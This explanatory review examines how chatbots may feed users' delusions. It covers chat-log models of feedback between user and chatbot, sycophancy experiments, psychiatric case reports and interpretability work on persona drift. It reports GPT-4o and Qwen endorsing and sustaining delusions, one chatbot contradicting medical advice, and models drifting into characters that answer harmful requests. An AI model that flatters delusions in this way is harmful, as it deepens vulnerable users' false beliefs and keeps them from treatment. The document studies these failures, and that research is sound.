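Mehta and colleagues label each message 1 if it endorses a delusion and 0 if it does not. They then predict each label from earlier labels, using the four pathways of the two-variable model: reinforcement (chatbot to human), mirroring (human to chatbot), entrenchment (human to self) and self-consistency (chatbot to self).

Each pathway has a running total, z, of the influence built up so far. The total starts at zero in every conversation and changes each time the speaker on the receiving end writes a message:

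z(t) = e^(−λ) × (z(t−1) + u(t))

For reinforcement and mirroring, the new input u is the number of endorsing messages the other party has sent since the speaker's last message. For the two self-influences, u is 1 if the speaker's previous message endorsed a delusion and 0 otherwise. The total decays at rate λ, so any influence halves every ln 2/λ of the speaker's messages.

Two equations turn these totals into predictions, using H for the human and C for the chatbot:

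- log-odds that the human's message endorses = α_H + β_CH z_CH + β_HH z_HH
- log-odds that the chatbot's message endorses = α_C + β_HC z_HC + β_CC z_CC

The α terms are starting levels, and each β is the strength of a pathway, with the source of the influence written first. The starting levels and strengths vary across participants around an average, while the decay rates are the same for everyone.

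The average starting levels are −2.98 for the human and −2.57 for the chatbot. With no influence built up, an average participant's message would therefore endorse a delusion 4.8% of the time, and the chatbot's 7.1% of the time. One endorsing message from the chatbot multiplies the odds for the human's next message by about 1.7, raising the probability from 4.8% to about 8%. One endorsing message from the human multiplies the chatbot's odds by about 3.5, raising the probability from 7.1% to about 21%.

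### Does the chatbot's side improve the predictions?

If the person drives the delusion and the chatbot merely follows, the chatbot's messages should not help predict the person's. Mehta and colleagues tested this by refitting the model without reinforcement, which removes the pathway's average strength, its variation between people, and its decay rate.

The full model fitted far better, with a chi-squared statistic of 2988.49 on 3 degrees of freedom. If the chatbot's messages carried no extra information, a value above about 16 would occur about once in a thousand tests. The comparison does not quite meet the conditions for that threshold, because a pathway of zero strength has no meaningful decay rate, but the statistic is so large that no reasonable correction would change the conclusion.

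The size of the statistic mainly reflects the number of messages. The statistic is twice the improvement in log-likelihood, so the improvement is about 1,494. If people wrote around half of the messages, that is less than 0.008 per human message. In other words, including reinforcement raises the probability that the model gives to a human message's label by less than 1% on average. Most human messages are ordinary and easy to predict either way, so the gain must be larger in the delusional stretches. Still, the test is better evidence that the chatbot's messages help predict what the person will write next than that they help a lot.

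The comparison also leaves out the opposite one-way model, in which the chatbot persuades the person without being influenced by them. The estimated mirroring is strong, so that model is unlikely to fit these chats.

### The strength and duration of each pathway

The table shows how a single message endorsing a delusion changes the odds that later messages by the speaker it influences will also endorse it. It excludes indirect effects, such as a chatbot reply that prompts the human to endorse the delusion again. The first two columns follow from the estimated strengths and decay rates, with half-lives measured in messages by the influenced speaker. The last column gives each pathway's average contribution across all relevant messages.

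| Pathway | Odds of next message | Odds of third message | Half-life | Mean influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement (chatbot to human) | × 1.7 | × 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Mirroring (human to chatbot) | × 3.5 | × 1.1 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Entrenchment (human to self) | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Self-consistency (chatbot to self) | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Mirroring has by far the strongest immediate effect, but that effect is almost gone by the third message. The effect of self-consistency is weaker at first but lasts much longer. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel. The person pushes it, and it then keeps the delusion going through its own earlier replies, which also have some effect on the person.

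Self-consistency has a mean influence of 1.09 over whole conversations, close to three times that of any other pathway. It raised the chatbot's odds of endorsing a delusion more than sevenfold in about a quarter of chatbot messages. Mirroring did so in 3.2%, and entrenchment had an effect that large in 2.8% of human messages. The chatbot's persistence thus appears to matter more than its readiness to agree with the latest message, though public discussion has focused mostly on agreement.

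The mean influence of a pathway depends on both its strength and how often the source endorses a delusion. Mirroring has a low mean influence partly because people endorse delusions in only a minority of their messages, so the chatbot usually has little to mirror.

Mehta and colleagues also conclude that chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on humans than humans have on chatbots, but both influences have half-lives of less than one message. They differ more clearly in how long a pathway's total influence stays high once it has risen. This persistence was still detectable nine messages later for reinforcement, compared with four for mirroring. But reinforcement can stay high because the chatbot keeps sending endorsing messages, which it does largely because of its self-consistency. The chatbot's longer influence on people may therefore come more from repetition than from the lasting effect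 of any single reply.

### Where an average conversation settles

The estimates can also show whether a conversation with these properties would run away into delusion. The calculation below is only a rough approximation and is not in the paper. It assumes that each party endorses delusions at a constant rate and solves for the rates that reproduce themselves, which are the fixed points of the loop.

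At a constant rate p, each running total settles at p/(e^λ − 1). For self-consistency this is about 3.2p, and multiplying by the average strength of 1.25 gives 4.0p. Doing the same for every pathway leaves two equations, with p_H for the human's rate and p_C for the chatbot's:

- log-odds of p_H = −2.98 + 0.92 p_C + 3.0 p_H
- log-odds of p_C = −2.57 + 1.6 p_H + 4.0 p_C

Only one pair of rates satisfies both. The chatbot endorses delusions in about 12% of its messages and the human in about 6.5%. These rates are higher than the starting levels of 7.1% and 4.8%, so the influences amplify the delusion, but an average conversation would level off at these rates instead of continuing to escalate.

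The result changes if the chatbot's self-consistency is stronger. Raising it by one standard deviation between participants (0.40), from 1.25 to 1.65, replaces 4.0 with about 5.3 in the second equation. A second resting point then appears, where the chatbot endorses delusions in about 93% of its messages and the human in about 16%. The lower resting point remains, with the chatbot's rate just under 20%, and the dividing line between the two is a chatbot rate of roughly a third. A conversation could stay near the lower point for a long time and then move to the higher one after a chance run of endorsing messages.

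The second resting point appears once the strength passes about 1.43. The 95% confidence interval for the average strength runs from 1.05 to 1.44, so the estimates don't quite rule out a second resting point even for an average participant.

The human's influence has surprisingly little to do with this high state. With the stronger self-consistency, the chatbot would still endorse delusions in nearly 90% of its messages if the human's messages had no effect on it. Near the average resting point, the loop gain between the two parties is only about 0.02, so if something raised the human's rate by ten percentage points, the chatbot's response would add only another 0.2 points to it. In these estimates, the two parties influence each other, but each one's earlier messages affect its later ones much more through self-consistency than through the other's replies. The name "bidirectional belief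 amplification" therefore fits less well than the comparison with the one-way model might suggest.

High rates of delusional messages can also come from the person. If a participant's starting level and entrenchment are both one standard deviation above average, the conversation has only one resting point, where both parties endorse delusions in more than 90% of their messages. This person would endorse delusions in about 85% of their messages even if the chatbot's messages had no effect on them. Such a person with an average chatbot would produce a long delusional transcript, and so would an average person with a very self-consistent chatbot, but the cause would be mainly the person in the first case and the chatbot in the second.

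The averages are a poor guide to the whole sample. The 6.5% rate for humans is less than half the 15.5% of user messages that Moore and colleagues classed as delusional. The approximation ignores most of the differences between people, and a few very delusional participants can raise the overall rate a great deal. It also ignores chance fluctuations and assumes that conversations last long enough to settle, which many of those with 14 messages or fewer would not. The 16% rate in the high state is probably close to the real 15.5% only by coincidence, since the real figure averages over quiet and delusional stretches.

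Most of the participants used GPT-4o, but the strength of the chatbot's self-consistency varied considerably between them. So nobody could determine that strength from the model's weights alone, even though it describes the chatbot's behaviour.

### Prediction and cause

The evidence for all four pathways is that earlier messages help to predict later ones. Economists call this Granger causality, after Clive Granger, who proposed the idea in 1969. Series X Granger-causes series Y if the past of both series predicts Y better than the past of Y alone. The name is misleading because X can pass this test without causing Y. For example, a falling barometer helps to forecast rain but doesn't cause it.

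The most obvious common cause of the user's and the chatbot's endorsements is the topic of the chat. Suppose a user spends half of their time with the chatbot on a theory about telepathy and the other half on recipes and emails. Each party endorses a delusion in 50% of its messages about the theory and 2% of its other messages, and neither influences the other. If the user's last message did not endorse a delusion, their next one has about a 47% chance of doing so when the chatbot has just endorsed one, and a 12% chance when it has not. The odds are more than six times as high after a chatbot endorsement, even though the chatbot has no influence on the user. Taking more of the chat history into account would make the current topic clearer and shrink this false effect, but some of it would remain whenever the topic changed.

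The model only partly corrects for this problem. It gives each participant their own starting level, since some people write delusional messages more often than others, but it does not give one to each conversation. The most active participant had 984 conversations, and presumably many had nothing to do with a delusion. When one conversation is consistently about a delusion and the next consistently is not, the model counts the difference as persistence within each conversation. This would exaggerate the two self-influences in particular, including the chatbot's self-consistency. Adding a starting level for each conversation would show how much of the flywheel remains.

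Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causes without an experiment, and they use the order of messages as the best available substitute. They nonetheless claim in their abstract to have the first quantitative evidence that these interactions can form feedback loops of delusion. On the project's website, they describe the results more carefully as "consistent with feedback loops", and the analysis supports no stronger claim.

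Researchers found some experimental support for self-consistency by deleting a chatbot's earlier replies from mathematics conversations. It is unknown whether the effect is as large in delusional conversations as the chat logs suggest.

### A sample without the people who shrugged it off

Everyone in the study had already come to harm. Someone who mentioned a wild theory, received an enthusiastic reply and laughed it off would have had no reason to join. Leaving such people out probably makes reinforcement look stronger than it is for most users. The study also has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show which strengths of feedback distinguish a spiral from an ordinary long conversation.

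Estimates of how people differ are also based on just 19 cases, however many messages each person sent. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the chatbot's self-consistency runs from 0.28 to 0.57. At the lower end, a participant one standard deviation above average would have a strength of 1.53, only slightly past the point where the high resting state appears.

### Written endorsement and private conviction

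A delusion endorsement is a property of a message, and a person's messages may not show how convinced they are. Someone who is completely convinced may spend an evening asking the chatbot to format a patent application without restating the belief. Someone who is role-playing may endorse a delusion for hours without believing any of it. When Brooks asked whether he sounded crazy, the belief was taking hold, but his question would not count as an endorsement. So the low human rate in the high resting state, 16%, does not mean that the person would be mostly unconvinced.

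Interviews give a better view of conviction, though on a much smaller scale. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Their conversations often began with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or joint work on ambitious theories. The chatbot sometimes became an "intellectual authority", and several people came to believe that it was alive or conscious. Some publicized their work, contacted outsiders or tried to get patents, and some lost sleep, money or relationships.

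Trying to patent an idea is stronger evidence of belief than any label on a message. However, these accounts come from people who now see the episode as a delusion, and they may remember differently how sure or doubtful they were. Nobody asked participants in either study how confident they were while the conversations were going on.

Beliefs also last from one conversation to the next, but the model of the feedback loop resets every influence to zero at the start of each chat. One participant in the chat logs had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several new conversations, revising it along the way. The influence clearly carried over between those conversations. ChatGPT's memory feature could have a similar effect without the user doing anything. The model can represent this carry-over only as a higher starting level for the participant,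 which makes part of the feedback loop look like a fixed trait of that person.

### Replies that push back

The model counts only endorsements, so it scores a reply that carefully refutes a delusion as zero, the same as a reply on an unrelated topic. After either one, the chatbot's earlier influence simply fades. The estimates don't capture whether a correction lowers the person's confidence or provokes them into defending the belief more strongly, so we can't use them to determine whether a firm objection halfway through would have ended the spiral.

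Because the chatbot tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, Mehta and colleagues argue that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a delusional reply, not only whether it avoids the first one. Moore and colleagues' replay tests in *DelusionEval* come close to this, since the new model had to continue from a context that contained the original chatbot's replies. On the same excerpts, GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies at a much lower rate than GPT-4o, which suggests that a differently trained model can break with a delusional history more easily.

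## Experiments that separate the loop from one-sided causes

In the chat logs, a chatbot's endorsements of a delusion help to predict the user's own endorsements, but a change of topic or a week without sleep could produce the same pattern. Experimenters can rule out such common causes by randomizing how the chatbot behaves or what the user expects of it. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, including sleep and prior beliefs. Random assignment can still leave it unclear whether feedback was involved, because a chatbot could change people's minds without responding to them.

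### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to people's beliefs under each of four explanations when researchers make a chatbot more agreeable, and when they give people replies that the chatbot wrote for someone else.

| Explanation | More agreeable chatbot | Replies written for someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Beliefs move further | People's own starting views matter less |
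| One-way persuasion | Beliefs move further | No difference |
| The person would have changed anyway | No difference | No difference |
| A common cause, such as lack of sleep | No difference | No difference |

Researchers who change only the chatbot can't tell whether a common cause changed the person or the person would have changed anyway. To find out, they would have to act on the suspected cause, for example by treating the insomnia.

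The simulation by Dohnány and colleagues lacks a yoked control. In this comparison, one person talks to the chatbot normally, while a partner also types messages but sees the replies written to the first person.

Cutting the feedback can leave average belief unchanged, which makes the result easy to misread. Suppose outside influences alone would bring one user's belief to a strength of 1 and another's to 3. In the two-variable model with a loop gain of 0.5, each user settles at double that level, 2 and 6. If they swap replies, the replies add 3 instead of 1 to the first user's belief and 1 instead of 3 to the second's, so both end up at 4. The average is 4 either way, but the feedback widens the gap between the users. Researchers should therefore measure how strongly each person's final belief depends on where they started. The average can also change if beliefs have tipping points, and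 the open-loop bot deluded fewer users in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

No published study appears to have used a yoked control with chatbot conversations, giving each user the replies written for a partner. One obstacle is that these replies would soon stop making sense, so a weaker effect on belief might only show that users had noticed the mismatch. Researchers could avoid this by copying the level of support instead of the words. If the fifth reply in the partner's conversation scored 8 out of 10 for support, the chatbot would write its own fifth reply to score 8, however confident or doubtful the user sounded.

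### Randomised tests of agreeable chatbots

Several teams have randomly assigned people to more or less agreeable chatbots. Their results depend heavily on the comparison group.

The effects look largest when the alternative is a chatbot that disagrees. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The one-sided choice of facts changed attitudes, and validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which is close to the mistake Chandra and colleagues built into their naive user. The paper was a preprint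 and had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost described it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Here too, the researchers compared it with a chatbot they had set up to avoid sycophancy, so the difference could come partly from that chatbot making people less sure of themselves.

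*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 participants, who were assigned a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one, which suggests that the choice of comparison matters. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, whereas a runaway loop should have made it rise. However, the chat history was reset after every conversation, so the chatbot's side of the loop started over each time.

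The sycophantic group became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. In the loop models, friends who don't share a belief reduce the loop gain, so a chatbot that made seeing those friends less appealing could raise the gain indirectly. But the difference was small, and the sycophantic group spent no less time with other people.

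In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people each make ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic version or nobody before deciding. The researchers measured polarisation, the gap in final choices between people who had leaned in opposite directions. A feedback loop should make this gap wider than it is with no chatbot.

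The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, yet the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than with no chatbot. This reduction in polarisation was weaker with the sycophantic version, which had a bias of 59 percentage points, but its users were still not significantly more polarised than people who used no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would polarise people.

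A likely reason is that even a one-sided chatbot raises some points the user hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. It also made them more confident, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, even as it brought their choices closer together. So greater confidence after a chat isn't necessarily the start of a spiral. But these were short decisions with clear instructions, and people who already believe they have made a great discovery may ignore the chatbot's less welcome points.

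Some of the harm from agreeable chatbots may come from the corrections they leave out. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of people's wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a highly sycophantic chatbot. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 33% for one that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one. With only 83 participants, the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots was not statistically significant.

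*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people. Some discussed feminism aloud with GPT-4o, while a control group recorded their views on it, to account for the effect of putting an opinion into words. When the researchers gave the model a position to hold, participants' opinions moved towards that position. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, but nearly every conversation contained it, so there was little variation to compare.

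All this evidence counts against the idea that people would have changed in the same way whatever the chatbot said, at least for ordinary opinions. But it doesn't distinguish a loop from one-way persuasion. A sycophantic chatbot could pick up the user's view from the opening message, argue for it, and produce the same results without responding to anything the user wrote later. The number-sequence experiment by Batista and Griffiths comes closer to separating the two, since one group saw random examples, but those examples were also much less favourable to people's guesses.

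### A debate in which the chatbot moved more

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured how both the person and the chatbot changed in the same conversations. They gave each of 266 participants one of 50 controversial topics. One group read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web. The other two groups spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against them. For one of these groups, the instructions also included the participant's personal details and initial argument.

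On a five-point scale, people's opinions moved by an average of 0.75 points after the fixed statement, 0.87 after the standard debate and 0.93 after the personalised one. The differences between these three averages could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's stated opinion moved by 1.19 points in the standard debates and 1.48 in the personalised ones. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended closer together mainly because the chatbot moved, compared with 36 where the person moved more.

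So mirroring appears to have been stronger than reinforcement, but both figures are hard to interpret. The human figures count movement in either direction, so a person who became more sure of their original view counts the same as one who moved toward the chatbot's. The margin of error on the effect of the standard debate is about 0.34 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. The chatbot figures have no real comparison group, because nobody talked to the chatbot in the fixed-statement condition and its change there was zero by definition. Some of its movement in the debates may have been drift from its assigned role that would happen in any long chat.

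The debates also started from disagreement, whereas a delusional spiral usually involves a chatbot that agrees with the user. On average, GPT-4o moved towards neutral without crossing to the user's side. Jiang and colleagues found that both sides changed their stance less often as a debate went on, and only occasionally after the 20th turn. A loop gain below 1 would explain this slowdown, but so would both sides running out of new arguments. A chatbot that yields to an opponent may behave differently with a user whose belief it has supported from the start.

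### A loop that runs through training

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes experiments with 1,401 people. The feedback loop it studies runs through training an AI on human judgements, not through conversation. In the main experiment, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people called 53% of all the sets sad. The researchers trained a neural network on these judgements, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

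New participants then did the task and saw the network's answer after giving their own. The share of sets they called sad before seeing its answer rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias did not grow.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with the same three-point lean towards sadness, it reproduced the lean without increasing it. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it classified every set as sad, because always giving the more common answer is the best guess when there is nothing else to learn. Human ratings of chatbot replies are inconsistent too, so training on them could exaggerate a mild preference for agreement, but this experiment did not use a language model.

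Nothing a participant did during the session changed the network's answers, so the loop was open for each participant. Their bias still grew by more than ten percentage points over 300 trials. A belief that keeps growing during a conversation therefore does not by itself show that the two parties are amplifying each other.

In another task, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. They reported that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had changed their judgements by the same amount. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews that ask people how much a chatbot swayed them.

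### Changing what users expect

Glickman and Sharot also told some participants that the AI was a person, and others that a person was an AI. When a partner disagreed with them, participants who believed the partner was an AI changed their answer 33% of the time if it was an AI and 32% if it was a person. Participants who believed the partner was a person changed their answer 17% of the time if it was an AI and 11% if it was a person. The label therefore affected these decisions more than whether the answers came from an AI or a person. This means the user's side of the loop depends partly on whether the user thinks the chatbot is an AI or a person.

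Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested the effect of expectations in conversation. They told each of 310 participants that a mental-health chatbot was caring, was manipulative or had no motives. Participants then chatted for about half an hour with either GPT-3 or ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. The description they heard did not affect which chatbot they got. According to Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative did.

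GPT-3's average trustworthiness rating was 5.1 out of 7 after the caring description, 4.6 after the neutral one and 3.8 after the manipulative one. ELIZA's was about 2 after all three. This is good evidence that expectations change how people judge a capable chatbot, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also say their work indicates a feedback loop, in which user and chatbot reinforce the user's idea of what the chatbot is like. The evidence for this is weaker. To study how the tone of the conversations changed, the researchers grouped participants by the motive each attributed to the chatbot after the chat, not by the description each had heard before it. A chat that went badly could therefore have led participants to decide that the chatbot was manipulative, rather than their suspicion making the chat go badly.

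The study's supplementary data show that among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both sides' messages became more negative. Among those who thought it was caring, GPT-3's messages became slightly more positive on one of two measures of tone, while the people's own messages showed no trend. Even the clearest trend explains only about 3% of the variation in tone. The chats with ELIZA showed almost no trends, as one would expect if a loop needs a chatbot that can pick up the user's tone, but few people found ELIZA convincing.

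### The case for the user alone

People had delusions about machines long before machines could answer them. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a narrative review, cites an 1810 account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 Tausk described patients who blamed "influencing machines" for their thoughts and movements. Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 show that delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. A radio doesn't adapt to its listener, so delusions can develop without a feedback loop. Perhaps chatbots, like radios, mostly give a new theme to illnesses that would have developed anyway.

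*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* lists four roles that AI can play in a delusion: catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. The history of radio is a useful comparison when someone has delusions about an AI without ever having talked to one. It doesn't fit the case of Allan Brooks well, because his delusion was about mathematics and included many details that ChatGPT had supplied.

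Hospital records suggest that such cases are rare among psychiatric patients. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of 215,712 patients and classed 28 as having AI psychosis and another 28 as having psychotic content related to AI. With so few cases, the link to chatbots could be coincidence, since many people who become psychotic will happen to use them. The counts may also be too low, because clinicians don't always ask about chatbot use or record it.

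*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that she had no history of psychosis but had several risk factors and had gone days without sleep. The chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." Her delusions cleared up with hospital care and antipsychotic medication, but returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication and gone back to prescription stimulants while still using chatbots heavily.

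The relapse gives the user-only explanation some support, because the medication and the stimulants had changed while the heavy chatbot use continued. Stimulants can cause psychosis and can also keep someone typing all night, so they could explain both the delusion and the long chats. But the relapse fits a loop equally well, with the stimulants as an outside push that the chatbot amplified. In a loop, removing either the stimulants or the chatbot would have helped, but one case can't show which explanation is right.

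A chatbot can also worsen an illness that something else started. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his 30s who had a drug-induced manic episode. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Contradicting medical advice could prolong an episode by keeping someone away from treatment, even if the drug alone started it.

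No randomised evidence exists for delusions, and some patients would probably have become ill whichever chatbot they used, or without using one. Hudon and Stip, in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, propose measuring whether heavy use has a stronger effect on people who are already vulnerable through trauma, poor sleep or a tendency to unusual beliefs, but they make no claim about causes. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, also expect an interaction between the user's vulnerabilities and the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements.

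### How much is due to each side

If the two sides interact, there may be no correct answer to how much of a spiral is due to the chatbot. In the two-variable model with the same persistence values as before (r = 0.8 and s = 0.7), a user with a = 0.1 and a chatbot with b = 0.2 settle at 1.5 times the level that outside influences alone would produce. Raising only a to 0.15 or only b to 0.3 brings this to 2 times, while raising both brings it to 4 times.

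The total increase is 2.5. If we count the user's change first, it contributes 0.5 and the chatbot's change contributes the other 2. If we count the chatbot's change first, the figures swap. The chatbot's share is therefore 80% or 20%, depending only on the order. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, but that equal split results from our choice to average, not from anything in the conversation.

It makes more sense to ask what would have happened if one side had been different. In the example with a loop gain of 1.33, either a less responsive user or a less responsive chatbot would have prevented the escalation. In this sense each side accounts for 100% of it, and the shares correctly add up to 200%. Evidence that the user was vulnerable, or that the chatbot was sycophantic, therefore doesn't show that the other side made no difference.

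The psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla takes both points seriously. Jutla told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause in the case of the woman who hoped to reach her brother. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, a letter responding to Pierre and colleagues, Jutla objects to the way AI is presented to the public and sees this as a bigger problem than the safety of individual products. The two positions are consistent, because a company can be responsible for a harm that its product only partly caused.

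Responsibility also depends on who could have foreseen the harm and reasonably prevented it. Developers are better placed to do both, since they see many conversations and can make a chatbot less sycophantic for all its users at once. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a single system-prompt instruction reduced sycophancy, though it also reduced warmth somewhat. Users can protect themselves too, by sleeping, avoiding drugs that put them at risk and showing their ideas to someone who will disagree. These precautions are easiest before a spiral begins, because someone who has been awake for several days and believes they have made a historic discovery may no longer see why they need them.

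## What the model's internals can and cannot explain

Companies can change their chatbots much more easily than they can change their users, so it would be convenient if studying the chatbot were enough to understand a spiral. Interpretability researchers, who study how a network produces its output, can read every weight and activation of a model that runs on their own machines. We can use basic probability theory to work out how much of a conversation this access covers.

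### The probability of a conversation

Write m₁ for the person's first message, r₁ for the first reply, and so on. The probability of a whole conversation is the probability of each piece of text given everything before it, multiplied together:

P(conversation) = P(m₁) × P(r₁ | m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁, r₁) × P(r₂ | m₁, r₁, m₂) × …

Grouping the replies and the messages gives

P(conversation) = [product of all P(reply | context, W)] × [product of all P(message | text so far, person)]

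where W stands for the chatbot's weights, and "person" covers everything that affects what this user types, including their sleep and their friends. This is an exact identity, and it holds for any chat.

The weights and activations determine the first product. Running the network on a context already gives the probabilities, so calculating the product doesn't require interpretability. The internals also explain why the probabilities are what they are and provide a way to change them.

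The second product contains neither weights nor activations, so we can't learn from the model's internals which contexts a person will create, or what that person would have written after a different reply.

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including the user's next message, so its weights contain a forecast of what people type. Researchers can measure that forecast's accuracy only by comparing it with what people write. Belief has to be modeled separately, as P(belief | conversation, person), because people don't always type what they think.

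### What a recorded chat makes possible

Interpretability researchers have a good answer to this argument. Once a conversation has ended, they don't have to predict what the person will say, because the messages are on file. They can feed each context back into the model and inspect the activations behind each reply. They can also delete an earlier reply or alter an activation and see how the output changes. Everything the person contributed stays fixed in such a replay.

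The algebra helps them further. Suppose a company wants to compare its current weights W with new weights W′. People respond to the text they read and not to the weights that produced it, so the person's terms are the same under both and cancel:

P(conversation | W′) / P(conversation | W) = product of all P(reply | context, W′) / P(reply | context, W)

A company with a large collection of transcripts, including those of users who stayed well, could weight each transcript by this ratio to estimate how often the new model would lead to spirals. This method, called importance sampling, requires no theory of the user.

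This method breaks down in long conversations. Suppose two models are so similar that the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for a single reply has a variance of only 0.1. Over 100 independent replies, the variance adds up to 10. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about 22,000 (e¹⁰) transcripts then carry only as much information as one. Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, so the ratios would vary far more. In effect, the person drops out of the calculation only if recorded users have already had the conversations that the new model would create.

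Replay is more useful for studying how a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones, which was the largest influence that Mehta and colleagues measured in the chat logs. That influence can pass through the context without involving the person. Researchers could keep the person's messages, replace one endorsing reply with a sceptical one, and see how long the difference lasts. This is difficult in practice because most of those logs came from GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not published.

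### Drift away from the assistant

Chat models normally write in the character of a helpful assistant, but they can slip into other characters during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each one. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for ordinary assistant replies. This difference is a direction in the model's activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it measures how assistant-like the model's state was.

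Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional troubles or the nature of AI, and especially when the user pressed the model to describe its own experience, a theme also common in the donated chat logs.

Drift makes harmful answers possible but not certain. Lu and colleagues had models reply in character, then sent them a harmful request. Replies farther from the assistant end tended to be followed by harmful answers more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon characters were about equally far from that end, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

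Lu and colleagues also tested whether the user's latest message predicts where the next reply falls on the axis. The message's meaning, expressed as a list of numbers, accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change since the previous reply. They conclude that a reply's position depends most strongly on the latest message, rather than on the position of the previous reply. This seems to conflict with the chat logs, in which the chatbot's earlier messages strongly influenced its later ones.

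The conflict may not be real, because Lu and colleagues did not report a prediction based on the previous position and so never compared it directly with one based on the latest message. As they note, the latest message also depends on the conversation before it, including the model's earlier replies.

The low 10% figure does not settle the matter either, because a change in position depends on the previous message as well as the latest one. Even a model that carried over nothing from its earlier replies could produce this figure. In such a model, if the latest message explained 65% of the variation in position and the effects of successive messages had a correlation of about 0.55, the latest message would explain only 10% of the variation in the change. To measure self-influence, researchers would have to keep the latest message the same and vary the earlier replies.

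The most direct evidence comes from altering the activations. Lu and colleagues limited how far the model could drift with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, nothing changes. Capping at several layers cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

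In one conversation, a user became convinced that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience with Qwen, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen's replies dismissed the worry and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When Lu and colleagues replayed the same messages with capping switched on, the replies hedged about consciousness and gently encouraged healthier behaviour.

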